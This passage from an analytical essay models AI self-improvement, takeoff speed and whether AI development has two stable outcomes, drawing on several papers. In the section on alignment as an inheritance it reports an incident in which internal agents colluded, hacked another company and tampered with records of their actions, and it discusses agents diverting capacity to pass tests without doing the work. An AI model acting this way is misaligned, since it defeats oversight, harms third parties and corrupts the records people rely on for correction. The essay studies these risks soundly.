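One could object that r need not be constant. Weak AI systems might contribute so little to research that r stays below 1, while stronger ones push it above 1. The capability level at which r passes 1 would then look like the ridge between two valleys, with self-improvement fading below that level and exploding above it.

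The point where returns stop diminishing isn't a ridge, because nothing below it pushes the system back down. In the standard model dA/dt is positive at every level, so diminishing returns slow growth but don't reverse it. Suppose ε is −0.2 until software is a hundred times better than today, and 0.39 after that. Growth slows from 0.154 to 0.061 a month, but the software still becomes a hundred times better after about 49 months, and the model blows up about 42 months later. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes a fixed number of human researchers, and the same result follows. A power of A rises in step with cumulative research, so the software eventually passes any given level as long as people keep working.

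"Eventually" may be a very long time. If ε were −1, reaching the hundredfold mark would take about 54 years and the thousandfold mark about 540. For anyone planning a career or a law, that is a plateau. But it responds to a push differently from a valley. If a lake's state is pushed only part of the way up the ridge, it returns to the valley floor and the effort is wasted. In the standard model, a one-off burst of research permanently brings the takeoff closer.

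### The population explosion due in November 2026

The human population once seemed to be heading for a blow-up of this kind. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. According to Li and colleagues, the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They noted that the population was still finite a month before that date.

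Their curve is the standard model with ε = 1, which makes the growth rate equal to one divided by the number of years left before the blow-up. That gives about 1.5% a year in 1960, with 67 years left, and 3.7% in 2000. Actual population growth peaked at around 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

The curve reflected a real feedback loop, in which more people produced more ideas and better technology could feed more people. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over very long stretches of history the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, so a population twice as large grew at twice the percentage rate. The loop weakened when families chose to have fewer children as countries got richer, so better technology no longer brought a matching rise in births. This new damping arose without the world running out of food or land. It was hardly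 visible in two thousand years of data because it had barely begun.

So a good fit in the past is weak evidence that a loop will keep its gain. But a hyperbolic model can be useful even if the real quantity never reaches infinity. Ord argues that such a model succeeds if it describes a large part of the growth better than the alternatives do. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will hit computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

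### When some of the research still needs people

Tadepalli drops the strong assumption of full automation. In his model, better AI raises both efficiency, meaning the amount of research each chip can do on tasks already automated, and capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do. The tasks complement one another, so even a huge amount of work on one is a poor substitute for work on another.

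This makes it possible to calculate the limit in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, is 0.5. Research can then never exceed 100 times what the people could manage alone, however many AI researchers work beside them. If the human share shrinks to a twentieth, the limit rises to 400 times. Progress in efficiency alone runs into this limit, while progress in capability alone fails because it spreads a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks.

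Tadepalli defines one version of r for efficiency and another for capability, and shows that acceleration sustains itself only if both are above 1. In the long run, the lower one governs growth. If either is 1 or lower, growth can still accelerate for a time, for example while AI is taking over a large batch of tasks, and then fade. A company that sees its research speeding up therefore can't infer from that alone that the speed-up will continue.

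### The time it takes to go round the loop

All the calculations so far assume that each improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, a laboratory has to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help with research, and training alone can take months. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that whether singular growth is possible depends on it.

Suppose A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A², with time in years. The solution reaches infinity after one year. If the same rule instead acts once a year, so that each year's A is last year's A plus its square, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. Its growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite on every date. With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if generation times shrink but never go below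 some positive minimum.

By Ord's Singularity Theorem, growth that comes in rounds is singular exactly when, over infinitely many rounds, the generation times sum to a finite total and the gains in A sum to infinity. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions. In it, AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

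Growth is singular only if both conditions hold, however strongly one of them is met. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, and growth is not singular even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and growth is singular even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A. Singular growth therefore depends mainly on rounds getting shorter, and hardly at all on how much each round increases A.

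Li and colleagues reach a matching conclusion from a continuous model. They keep the standard equation but, to allow for a deployment lag, make research labour depend on earlier software instead of current software. With any fixed lag, however short, there is no blow-up at any value of r. The proof proceeds one lag at a time. If the lag is three months, research labour over the next three months depends only on software that already exists, so both the labour and the progress it can make are finite. The same argument then applies to the following three months, and so on.

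Growth is still fast when r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r over each lag. With a three-month lag and r = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, software a thousand times better than the baseline becomes a million times better about 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better about 6.4 months after that. The theorem applies only if every part of the feedback is subject to the lag. A second channel that works instantly, such as a model improving the tools it is using at that moment, would need a separate analysis.

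Ord doubts that generation times can fall anywhere near zero. Some loops take decades, like developing a successor to today's chip-making machines. Loops that take seconds, like rewriting the software around a model, affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher and probably run out of improvements quickly. If each round multiplies capability by a constant factor, he expects growth to start at the exponential rate that human research sustains, speed up as automation shortens the rounds, settle at a much faster exponential rate when the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off at some ceiling.

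Nothing in this sequence goes to infinity, but it could still be dangerous. Ord notes that research running at ten times its present speed would produce a decade of progress each year, even if the curve kept the same shape.

### A ceiling that stays put while the climb gets faster

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the generation time and a ceiling in one model. The model's central quantity, the recursive reproduction number, works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. It measures whether a small improvement leads to a larger or smaller one in the next cycle.

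Suppose a company makes an advance in AI that could raise research productivity by 6%, but only half of that gain survives testing, integration and retraining to reach the next system. The advance also uses up easy ideas, which makes further progress 4% harder. The reproduction number is then 3 divided by 4, or 0.75, and the effect of the advance fades from cycle to cycle. If the company improved its procedures so that 80% of the gain got through, the number would be 1.2, above the threshold of 1, and the effect would grow even though the company's AI was no more capable.

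The number describes what happens to a small disturbance along a path of rising capability. When it is below 1, "fades" means that a laboratory's slight lead in capability shrinks, even though everyone's capability keeps rising.

In the basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips doesn't change the reproduction number, because it speeds up the feedback and the exhaustion of ideas equally. Extra effort also can't make amplification arbitrarily fast. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, a small advantage can at best double every six months.

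Burtsev then adds a frontier, a level of capability that the current approach to AI cannot pass. Research gets harder without limit as capability nears the frontier, so the reproduction number eventually falls towards zero, however strong the feedback was. His scenarios place the frontier at 1, artificial general intelligence at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, artificial general intelligence is 24 years away, a figure he chose to roughly match expert surveys. The scenarios differ only in the feedback gain, and his formula gives the highest reproduction number in each.

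| Feedback gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

As the gain increases, the interval between the two thresholds shrinks from 72 years to less than six months, but every scenario approaches the same ceiling. The waiting times shorten continuously rather than splitting into two groups, and they don't jump when the reproduction number first passes 1. With a gain of 3, the reproduction number stays above 1 only while capability rises from about 0.11 to 0.30, well short of general intelligence, but this brief period still brings superintelligence forward by decades.

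The gains in the table are assumptions, since nobody has measured the gain directly, and the years are only as reliable as those assumptions. A new architecture or training method might also raise the frontier and start another burst of amplification, so progress could come in several episodes separated by slower periods.

### Several laboratories

Laboratories also learn from one another, which can move them across the threshold. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each passes on 0.4 of any improvement to the other. After one cycle, an improvement of 1 in one laboratory becomes 0.7 there and 0.4 in the other, a total of 1.1. After another cycle the total is 1.21. Together, the laboratories sustain amplification that neither could sustain alone. Burtsev proves the general result for any number of laboratories in a model without delays.

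He compares three invented research environments. In the closed one, laboratories have strong internal feedback but share little, and superintelligence arrives 6.1 years after general intelligence. In the open one, every laboratory is below the threshold on its own and research effort is 20% lower, but improvements spread easily and the interval is only 2.8 years. In the third, blocs of countries compete, with 20% more effort than in the closed case but slower sharing. General intelligence arrives soonest there, and superintelligence follows about 4.4 years later.

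In Burtsev's model, many organisations sharing small improvements can produce a fast takeoff, though not necessarily one with a single winner. Hanson pictured this kind of spread-out progress in his debate with Yudkowsky, and it is usually a reason to expect a slower takeoff. This also means that measuring feedback inside one company could miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

### Diverting effort to safety

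Li and colleagues show that a fixed cut in research effort, like an increase, changes the pace of growth but cannot prevent a blow-up. Moving half of the automated workforce from capability research to other work, such as safety, makes the standard model's blow-up take about 2.6 times as long, or 44 months in the worked example. Diverting a share that grows with capability can prevent the blow-up altogether. With r = 1.386, growth becomes exponential instead of singular if the diverted share is 47% when software is ten times better than today and 85% when it is a thousand times better.

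They also model a race between capability and oversight, where the diverted workers improve people's ability to monitor and control AI. If the split of workers is fixed, the ratio of oversight to capability goes to either zero or infinity as the blow-up approaches, depending on how quickly ideas run out and how much extra labour helps in each field. The size of the split affects the limit only if the two fields' growth exponents are exactly equal.

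This is the closest these models come to an all-or-nothing result about safety, but it has two weaknesses as support for that view. First, the result depends on the exponents, not the starting point, so it is another threshold in conditions rather than a choice between two stable states. Second, the ratio reaches its extreme only at a blow-up that no real system will complete. Before then, it can take any value in between.

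### Testing for a blow-up

Most of these results rely on an exact equation that nobody has confirmed. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives conditions that need only a bound on growth. If capability I always grows at least as fast as aI^p, where a > 0 and p > 1, it must blow up by a date that can be calculated. If its growth rate never exceeds a fixed multiple of I, it cannot blow up. Setting p = 1 + ε makes the latest possible blow-up date 1/(εg), as in the standard model, where growth exactly equals the bound.

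They also derive limits from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a data centre with limited power can process information only so fast. To rule out a blow-up, the theorem also assumes that the capability a system gains from each unit of processing rises no faster than in proportion to its existing capability. Applying the theorem therefore still requires knowing something about returns.

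They propose estimating p from records that companies already keep, by comparing how fast capability grows at different levels of capability. They mistakenly state that rescaling the benchmark scores leaves p unchanged. Ord points out that progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on the logarithm of that scale. The same progress then has p = 1 on the first scale and p = 0 on the second. The capability scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend also has a maximum, because it measures how far benchmark errors have fallen towards a minimum that no system can beat. Capability on that scale therefore cannot go to infinity, whatever the value of p.

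Even on a good scale, a value of p above 1 over some range would be limited evidence of a blow-up. Ord stresses that whether a model blows up depends on growth at every level up to infinity. Measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached.

Jafari and colleagues' framework includes a money loop that behaves differently from the standard model. In this loop, capital K grows through reinvestment and shrinks through depreciation. With invented numbers, and leaving out the cost of deploying AI, let dK/dt = 0.1K^1.5 − 0.2K. At K = 5, reinvestment exceeds depreciation, so capital grows faster and faster until the model blows up. At K = 3, depreciation is larger, and capital shrinks towards zero. Under otherwise identical conditions, the outcome depends on whether capital starts above or below K = 4. Depreciation creates this threshold because it is a restoring force, unlike ideas getting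 harder to find. The loop still has only one stable state, at zero, because nothing stops the growth above K = 4.

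## What it takes for AI development to have two stable outcomes

The standard growth model has no second stable state because nothing in it pushes capability back down. Adding a loss changes that. The equation below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model fitted to AI:

dx/dt = gx²/(1 + x²) − dx

Here x is the level of something that helps to sustain itself. The first term is the feedback, which is tiny when x is small, strengthens quickly as x grows, and levels off at g. The second term is a restoring force, which removes a fixed fraction d of x per unit of time.

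With g = 1 and d = 0.4, feedback and loss balance at x = 0, x = 0.5 and x = 2. At x = 0.4, feedback adds 0.138 and loss removes 0.160, so x falls towards 0. At x = 0.6, feedback adds 0.265 and loss removes 0.240, so x rises towards 2. The feedback gain, which is the slope of the feedback term, is 0 at x = 0, 0.64 at x = 0.5 and 0.16 at x = 2. Small disturbances die away where the gain is below the loss rate of 0.4 and grow where it is above, so 0 and 2 are stable states and 0.5 is the threshold between them.

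If g falls slowly from 1 to 0.8, the upper state falls from 2 to 1 and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1. They meet in a fold at g = 2d. The feedback per unit of x is at most g/2, so once g/2 is below d, loss exceeds feedback at every positive x and x decays to 0.

A temporary drop in g can also make x collapse. Suppose g drops from 1 to 0.6 while x is at 2. It takes x about 11.7 units of time to fall to 0.5. If g returns to 1 after ten units, x recovers to 2, but if it returns after thirteen, x keeps falling to 0 even though g is back at its original value. In this version, no increase in g can bring x back from 0, because there is nothing left to amplify. With a small constant inflow of 0.02 added to the equation, the upper state exists until g falls below about 0.76, and the lower state until g rises above about 2.02. Between those values both states are stable, and which one the system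 is in depends on its history.

### Taking the ingredients out one at a time

The worked model can have two stable states only if it includes feedback that strengthens with x, a levelling-off at high x, and a restoring force. Throughout the table, g = 1 and d = 0.4.

| Rule for dx/dt | What is missing | Long-run behaviour from a positive start |
|---|---|---|
| x²/(1 + x²) − 0.4x | Nothing | Settles at 0 or 2, depending on the start |
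| x/(1 + x) − 0.4x | Feedback that strengthens | Settles at 1.5 |
| x² − 0.4x | Levelling off | Falls to 0 from below 0.4, goes to infinity from above it |
| x²/(1 + x²) | Restoring force | Rises without limit |

The second row is the easiest to mistake for the first. Its feedback is positive at every level, but relative to x it is strongest when x is small and weakens as x grows. x settles at g/d − 1 if g is larger than d and at 0 otherwise. As g rises past d, the resting point rises from 0 with no jump and no hysteresis.

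The fourth row lacks a restoring force, and ideas getting harder to find cannot provide one, because that only slows growth. Anyone who claims that AI outcomes are all-or-nothing therefore has to identify a quantity that shrinks when the feedback driving it is too weak.

### What could push capability back

Capability is the obvious candidate for x, and it meets the first two conditions fairly easily. Better systems may contribute more than proportionally to research, and every growth model has a ceiling. The restoring force is harder to find, because an algorithm stays discovered and companies can copy a trained model at almost no cost. In Burtsev's model, the capability gained during a burst of amplification remains after the burst ends.

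A pause doesn't change this by itself. In the standard model, if every laboratory stopped work for two years, progress would resume from where it had left off. Regulation acts as a restoring force only if it removes more capability as capability grows. A law that forbids systems above some level sets a ceiling but doesn't reduce capability below it. Forcing companies to withdraw systems already in use does reduce their use, but the knowledge of how to build them remains.

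Equipment and money do drain away. Jafari and colleagues include losses of computing power, energy and data in their equations, along with the depreciation of capital. So x could instead be the research capacity in use, meaning the chips, power and staff that AI companies can pay for. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more capacity, and that capacity produces better AI. Chips go out of date, and staff leave when the money stops. If weak systems earn almost nothing and strong ones make whole new industries possible, this loop could meet all three conditions. A long enough funding shortage could then leave the industry in a low state, as the thirteen-unit cut did in the worked model.

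But the software would still exist after the drought, and each new chip would do more with it than the industry's first chips did, so g would be higher during the recovery. That makes a permanent low state hard to sustain. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models investment and the spread of technology on a network. Above a critical level of investment, steady growth in the model gives way to cycles. When investment and spread are both high, the cycles become irregular booms and busts, so a bust is temporary rather than a stable state.

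### Control that depends on having control

In the race modelled by Li and colleagues, if the split of workers is fixed, the ratio of oversight to capability goes to zero or infinity, depending on which has the larger growth exponent. Oversight's exponent is λ_S − β_S, where λ_S sets how much extra labour helps oversight research and β_S sets how quickly that research gets harder. If λ_S alone is below capability's exponent ε, oversight stops improving at a finite level while capability grows without bound.

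Oversight can still fall behind when capability growth is slowed. Li and colleagues give an example in which λ is 2, β is 1, and laboratories move a growing share of the workforce to oversight as capability rises, just fast enough to turn the blow-up into exponential growth. Oversight research has λ_S = 1 and β_S = 2, so labour helps it less and its problems get harder faster. If capability and oversight both start at 1, then by the time capability has grown about 22,000-fold, 99.3% of the workforce is on oversight, yet the ratio of oversight to capability has fallen to about 1% of its initial value.

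Neither result is bistability, because in these equations losing oversight doesn't make it harder to regain. Capability grows at the same pace whether or not people understand the systems. If people needed some control in order to keep control, the starting point could affect the outcome.

One way this could happen is through changes in human skill, which several recent models include. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model how a person's skill changes along with the share of tasks they delegate to AI. Skill grows with practice and decays with disuse. If the share is fixed, skill has a single stable level. At the default decay rate, someone who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up with a skill level of about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever level they started at.

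In the second version of the model, people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do. This version has two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and one with no skill and complete delegation. In the default case, where the AI's skill is 0.5, a person who starts at the same level keeps their skill if they begin by delegating less than a third of their tasks and loses it if they begin with more. With a better AI, more starting points lead to the unskilled state. The second stable state comes entirely from reliance adapting to results, because the two versions are otherwise identical.

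*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) finds a similar pair of states but draws a harsher conclusion. In its model, skill near zero hardly recovers even after the AI is removed, because learning requires existing skill. The paper cites an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on exams without it, and a study of experienced endoscopists whose detection rate for precancerous growths fell by 21% after twelve weeks with AI assistance. These findings support the claim that skill erodes, but they don't show that a second stable state exists.

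The main test in that paper has the same gap. Park and colleagues fitted 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and their equation did well with only three parameters. But they treated internet adoption as an input that does not respond to skill. When delegation is set from outside in this way, their skill equation has only one stable level, so the fit cannot distinguish a bistable loop from plain forgetting. The unskilled state is also nearly permanent in their model because beginners can learn so little, whereas most children learn arithmetic despite starting with none.

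### When knowledge is shared

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) applies the idea to a whole community, using a model that contains all three ingredients. People study to make better decisions about their own situation, and as a by-product they add to a shared stock of general knowledge. A larger stock makes studying more worthwhile, which is the feedback. The world keeps changing, so old knowledge loses its value, which is the restoring force. The same change sets a ceiling on how much anyone can know about the present. In the model, AI gives people good personal advice, which reduces their reason to study.

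Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward falls. In the model, effort e lowers a person's payoff by e^α/α. When the stock of general knowledge is small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to its square, while the effort people choose is proportional to the stock raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). When α = 1.2, effort is very responsive to the reward. If the stock halves, the effort needed falls to 25% of what it was, but the effort supplied falls to about 18%, so the stock keeps shrinking. When α = 1.5, the effort supplied falls only to 50%, so the stock recovers. The threshold is α = 1.25. Below it, a state with no general knowledge is stable, and a state with plenty of it can be stable as well.

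As AI becomes more accurate, more starting points lead to collapse. Past a certain accuracy, the high-knowledge state disappears, as the upper state did in the worked model. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes the same structure for a person's ability to adapt, with a stable state at zero, a stable high state, and a threshold between them. When AI assistance is heavy enough, the high state meets the threshold and disappears.

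A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a two-step remedy. A temporary moratorium on AI agents would rebuild public knowledge above the tipping point, and a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy would then keep it there. Because of hysteresis, the cap alone would not restore public knowledge in a community that had already fallen below the tipping point.

Two of the objections in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) bear directly on whether there are two stable states. The first is that the result depends on how responsive learning effort is, which nobody has measured. The second is that the model assumes AI produces no general knowledge of its own. That assumption already looks doubtful. According to Li and colleagues, in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three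 of them the next day because of a sign error. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI generates knowledge without people. The low state still exists in that version, provided that the AI's contribution is not a perfect substitute for human effort, but it is no longer at zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume identical people who each live for one period. Robbins criticizes this in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, arguing that generations overlap and that including older people would change the paper's core results on stability. Older people who pass on their knowledge would add an inflow of knowledge, and even a small inflow can remove the low state if the feedback is strong enough.

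The link from lost skill to lost control over AI is less well supported. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this link using natural selection. In the model, people can restrict how AI systems reproduce only if they keep abilities that don't depend on AI. When AI failures are rare, selection may preserve too little of that independence, and control weakens without anyone deciding to give it up. This resembles gradual disempowerment, a scenario Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues listed finding the tipping points in human influence as a research priority. A gradual loss is compatible with a fold, but equally with a smooth decline that people could reverse at any stage.

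### Alignment as an inheritance

If AI systems build their successors, the successors may inherit their faults. Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) argued that these faults could still be corrected if the first system is corrigible, meaning that it helps people notice and fix its mistakes and doesn't resist being changed. Such a system would try to make its successor corrigible too, because its operators want that. Christiano described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, so a system that starts close enough to acceptable behaviour would move closer to it over time.

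The opposing view is that errors compound. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, since almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off or altered. On that view, a slightly flawed system would tend to resist having its flaw corrected.

The two sides disagree about whether inherited misalignment shrinks or grows from one generation to the next. Let e be a generation's misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose each new generation adds an error of 0.01. If people and the system together remove a fifth of the inherited error each time, e settles at 0.05. If the inherited error instead grows by a tenth each time, e passes 0.5 within twenty generations.

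Both could be true at different levels of e. Suppose that correction works while e is below 0.1, and that above 0.1 the system hides enough of its faults for them to grow. A lineage that starts at 0.08 then improves to 0.05, and one that starts at 0.12 gets steadily worse until it is as misaligned as it can be. The aligned state would then have a basin with an edge at 0.1, but the basin would be fragile. If larger jumps in capability raised the fresh error to 0.03 per generation, the settling point would move to 0.15, which is beyond the edge. Even the descendants of a perfectly aligned first system would then cross 0.1 in the fifth generation.

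The numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Chan and colleagues regard using AI to oversee AI dependably as an unsolved problem, and warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. They also describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The tampering matters most for the basin argument, because people rely on such records to correct the next system. It is evidence that correction can weaken as behaviour gets worse. However, investigators did find out what had happened, and the incident doesn't show where the basin's edge might be.

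Misaligned behaviour could also have two stable levels without any inheritance. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents pursue both the firm's profit and a score they can earn from an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work. As agents divert more capacity to that task, a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output becomes more likely.

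Two effects limit diversion. When agents do less useful work, wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. Each further bit of diversion also adds less to the score. A higher risk of disaster increases diversion, because it lowers the profit an agent can expect from useful work without changing the score. Pinter's example has three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity. The feedback gain is below 1 at the outer two and above 1 at the middle one, as in the worked model once its gain is divided by its loss rate.

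The example also contains a fold. As agents put more weight on the score, the low-diversion equilibrium vanishes at a weight of about 0.027. This leaves only the high-diversion equilibrium, which exists at any weight above about 0.017.

These results depend on an extreme disaster. The example assumes a disaster that destroys 99% of output, with a probability of about 14% in the low-diversion equilibrium and 99% in the high-diversion one. Pinter derives a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium, and the example would meet it if the disaster destroyed half of output and everything else stayed the same. The feedback also disappears if the disaster cuts the agents' score by the same proportion as profits. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central answers gave one equilibrium with fairly low diversion. This is weak evidence, but it points away from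 two stable outcomes for now. Pinter adds that the stability of the outer equilibria describes how agents revise their expectations, and that the model doesn't specify how an economy would move from one to the other.

### Who holds the lead

Of the candidates, only the distribution of power is split by the growth equation itself. If two projects follow dA/dt = cA^(1+ε) with the same c and ε, A^(−ε) changes at the constant rate −εc for both, so the difference between the leader's A^(−ε) and the follower's never changes.

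If ε is positive, both quantities shrink towards zero and the leader's reaches it first. At that moment the leader's capability is infinite and the follower's is still finite, so the ratio of their capabilities diverges. If ε is negative, both quantities grow without limit, the fixed difference becomes negligible, and the ratio tends to 1. At ε = 0 the ratio stays at its starting value.

When ε is positive, an equal split of the two projects' combined capability is unstable, and complete dominance by either project is stable. A small early advantage decides which project dominates. This fits the definition of bistability better than any other behavior of the growth equation, although one project dominates in both stable states and they differ only in which one.

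The divergence comes late. Suppose the leader has the growth rate in the earlier worked example, with ε = 0.39 and a blow-up after 16.7 months, and starts with software 10% better than the follower's. The leader's software is 1.4 times as good as the follower's after a year, 2.3 times after 15 months and 5.7 times after 16 months. The follower stays about 19 days behind throughout, so its blow-up comes about 19 days after the leader's. With ε = −0.39, the 10% lead would shrink to about 2% in five years.

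The effect on the balance of power depends on what a leader could do with 19 days. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no actor can vastly outthink the others, and that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Near the blow-up, 19 days might amount to several doublings. But the model stops applying before the blow-up, and a project whose training runs take three months cannot use a 19-day lead in the way the equation implies.

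Copying also works against the leader. A small lead, measured as a logarithm, grows at a rate of εg, where g is now the growth rate of capability. In the example, εg starts at 6% a month. If the follower can close more than 6% of the gap each month by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers or stealing its code, the lead shrinks. Copying at a fixed rate wouldn't be enough for long, though, because εg rises to about 60% a month after 15 months. Chan and colleagues mention that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, but in Burtsev's network of laboratories the same spread can also speed up the whole field.

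### Racing safely or unsafely

Competition might also have two stable patterns of behaviour, one in which everyone is careful and one in which nobody is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies a game in which two players repeatedly choose between safe development, which moves them one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps and gives a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raises the player's own risk of a setback if they win or tie, up to a fixed maximum. When that maximum is between about 52% and 92%, all-safe and all-unsafe play are both stable. Only all-unsafe play is stable below that range, and only all-safe play is stable above it.

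They then had 338 people play. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and neither did their attitude to risk. Looking back over the data, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, or when they were falling behind. Such mutual responses could keep a race in an unsafe state.

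The measured response is much too weak to produce two stable outcomes by itself. An unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by a factor of roughly 1.9. If a player would choose unsafe half the time after a safe move, they would choose it about 65% of the time after an unsafe one. The player's rate would then change by only 15 percentage points if the opponent switched from always safe to always unsafe, and pairs would settle at a single intermediate rate of about 59%, whatever they did in the first round. The two stable patterns in the theory depend on a slower process, in which players abandon strategies that do badly and copy those that do well. An AI laboratory can't easily switch strategies this way if a bad one ends the game. The setback in the experiment also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas in a real race much of the danger would fall on other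 people.

### One or two variables for a whole society

All these models reduce a great deal to a few numbers. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) discuss the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but concede that neither has an agreed measure on a single scale. If x has no agreed meaning, it is hard to say that it has crossed a threshold. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes models of AI races for mostly assuming that the winner takes all and ignoring the society around the race, including what users expect and how closely regulators look.

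Leaving out a sector can also reverse a model's conclusion about whether to cut AI capacity. In Pinter's one-sector model, firms install too much AI capacity, and under fairly general conditions a small coordinated cut makes people better off. With a second sector, if device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws the AI agents in software back to useful work. Total diversion can then fall as capacity grows.

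Adding variables to a model need not remove the two stable states. Huang and Vishnoi extended their model to several skills, to AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others, and to people who misjudge how well the AI performs. The two outcomes remained in each case, though with several skills the boundary between them became a surface instead of a curve. Small models should also be useful when a stable state approaches a fold, because disturbances in most directions still die away quickly and the system moves slowly along a single direction, which one variable can describe. For this reason, a single equation can sometimes describe the murkiness of a lake with hundreds of species.

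This reply works only if there is a fold, and it leaves open which combination of measurements would serve as x. Differences between parts of a society could also make the jump hard to see. Suppose that a hundred professions each follow the worked model, with loss rates spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.5. As g falls from 1 to 0.6, they collapse one after another, so the total falls in small steps and the decline looks gradual. But if each collapse lowers g for the remaining professions, a few early collapses could make all the others collapse at once.

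## How forecasts become two-peaked without two stable outcomes

A forecast of AI outcomes can have two peaks even if AI development has only one stable outcome. The forecaster may not know whether some quantity is above or below a threshold, or chance may determine how soon progress takes off. Some states of the world may be impossible to leave. The forecast may also average the predictions of two camps of experts, or use a scale that compresses the middle.

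### One peak in r, two in capability

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that puts r, the returns to research effort, between 0.727 and 2.094 with 90% confidence. Li and colleagues fit a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a single peak, to that range. This distribution gives a 74% chance that r is above 1, in which case growth in the model accelerates.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses that curve, keeps β at 1.01, starts software quality growing at g = 0.154 a month, and adds an invented ceiling at a million times today's quality. Without the ceiling, software quality would reach infinity after 1/(εg) months, where ε = 1.01(r − 1). For that to happen within 24 months, r must be above about 1.27, which has a probability of 47%. With the ceiling, these cases collect at a million times today's quality.

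| Software quality compared with today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 times | 46% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 to 100 times | 25% | 34% | 5% |
| 100 to 1,000 times | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 10,000 to 1 million times | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| 1 million times (the ceiling) | 25% | 47% | 68% |

After two years, the forecast has one peak at the ceiling and another between 10 and 100 times today's quality. Outcomes between the peaks are less likely because few values of r lead to them. Software reaches between 100 and a million times today's quality only if r is between about 1.10 and 1.26, a range with only 17% of the probability.

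The peaks change with the forecast horizon. After six months, only 5% of cases have reached the ceiling, so the forecast is close to having one peak. After that, the upper peak grows while the lower one shrinks and moves up. By twenty years 86% of cases have reached the ceiling, and by fifty years 92% have. All of them eventually reach it, because diminishing returns slow the climb without stopping it. So the model has a single final level, and the two peaks only reflect how long different values of r take to reach it.

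The wide gap between the peaks also depends on assuming a high ceiling. If the ceiling were only 100 times today's quality, the peaks would be close together. The calculation also holds r constant over a million-fold improvement, which nobody has reason to expect.

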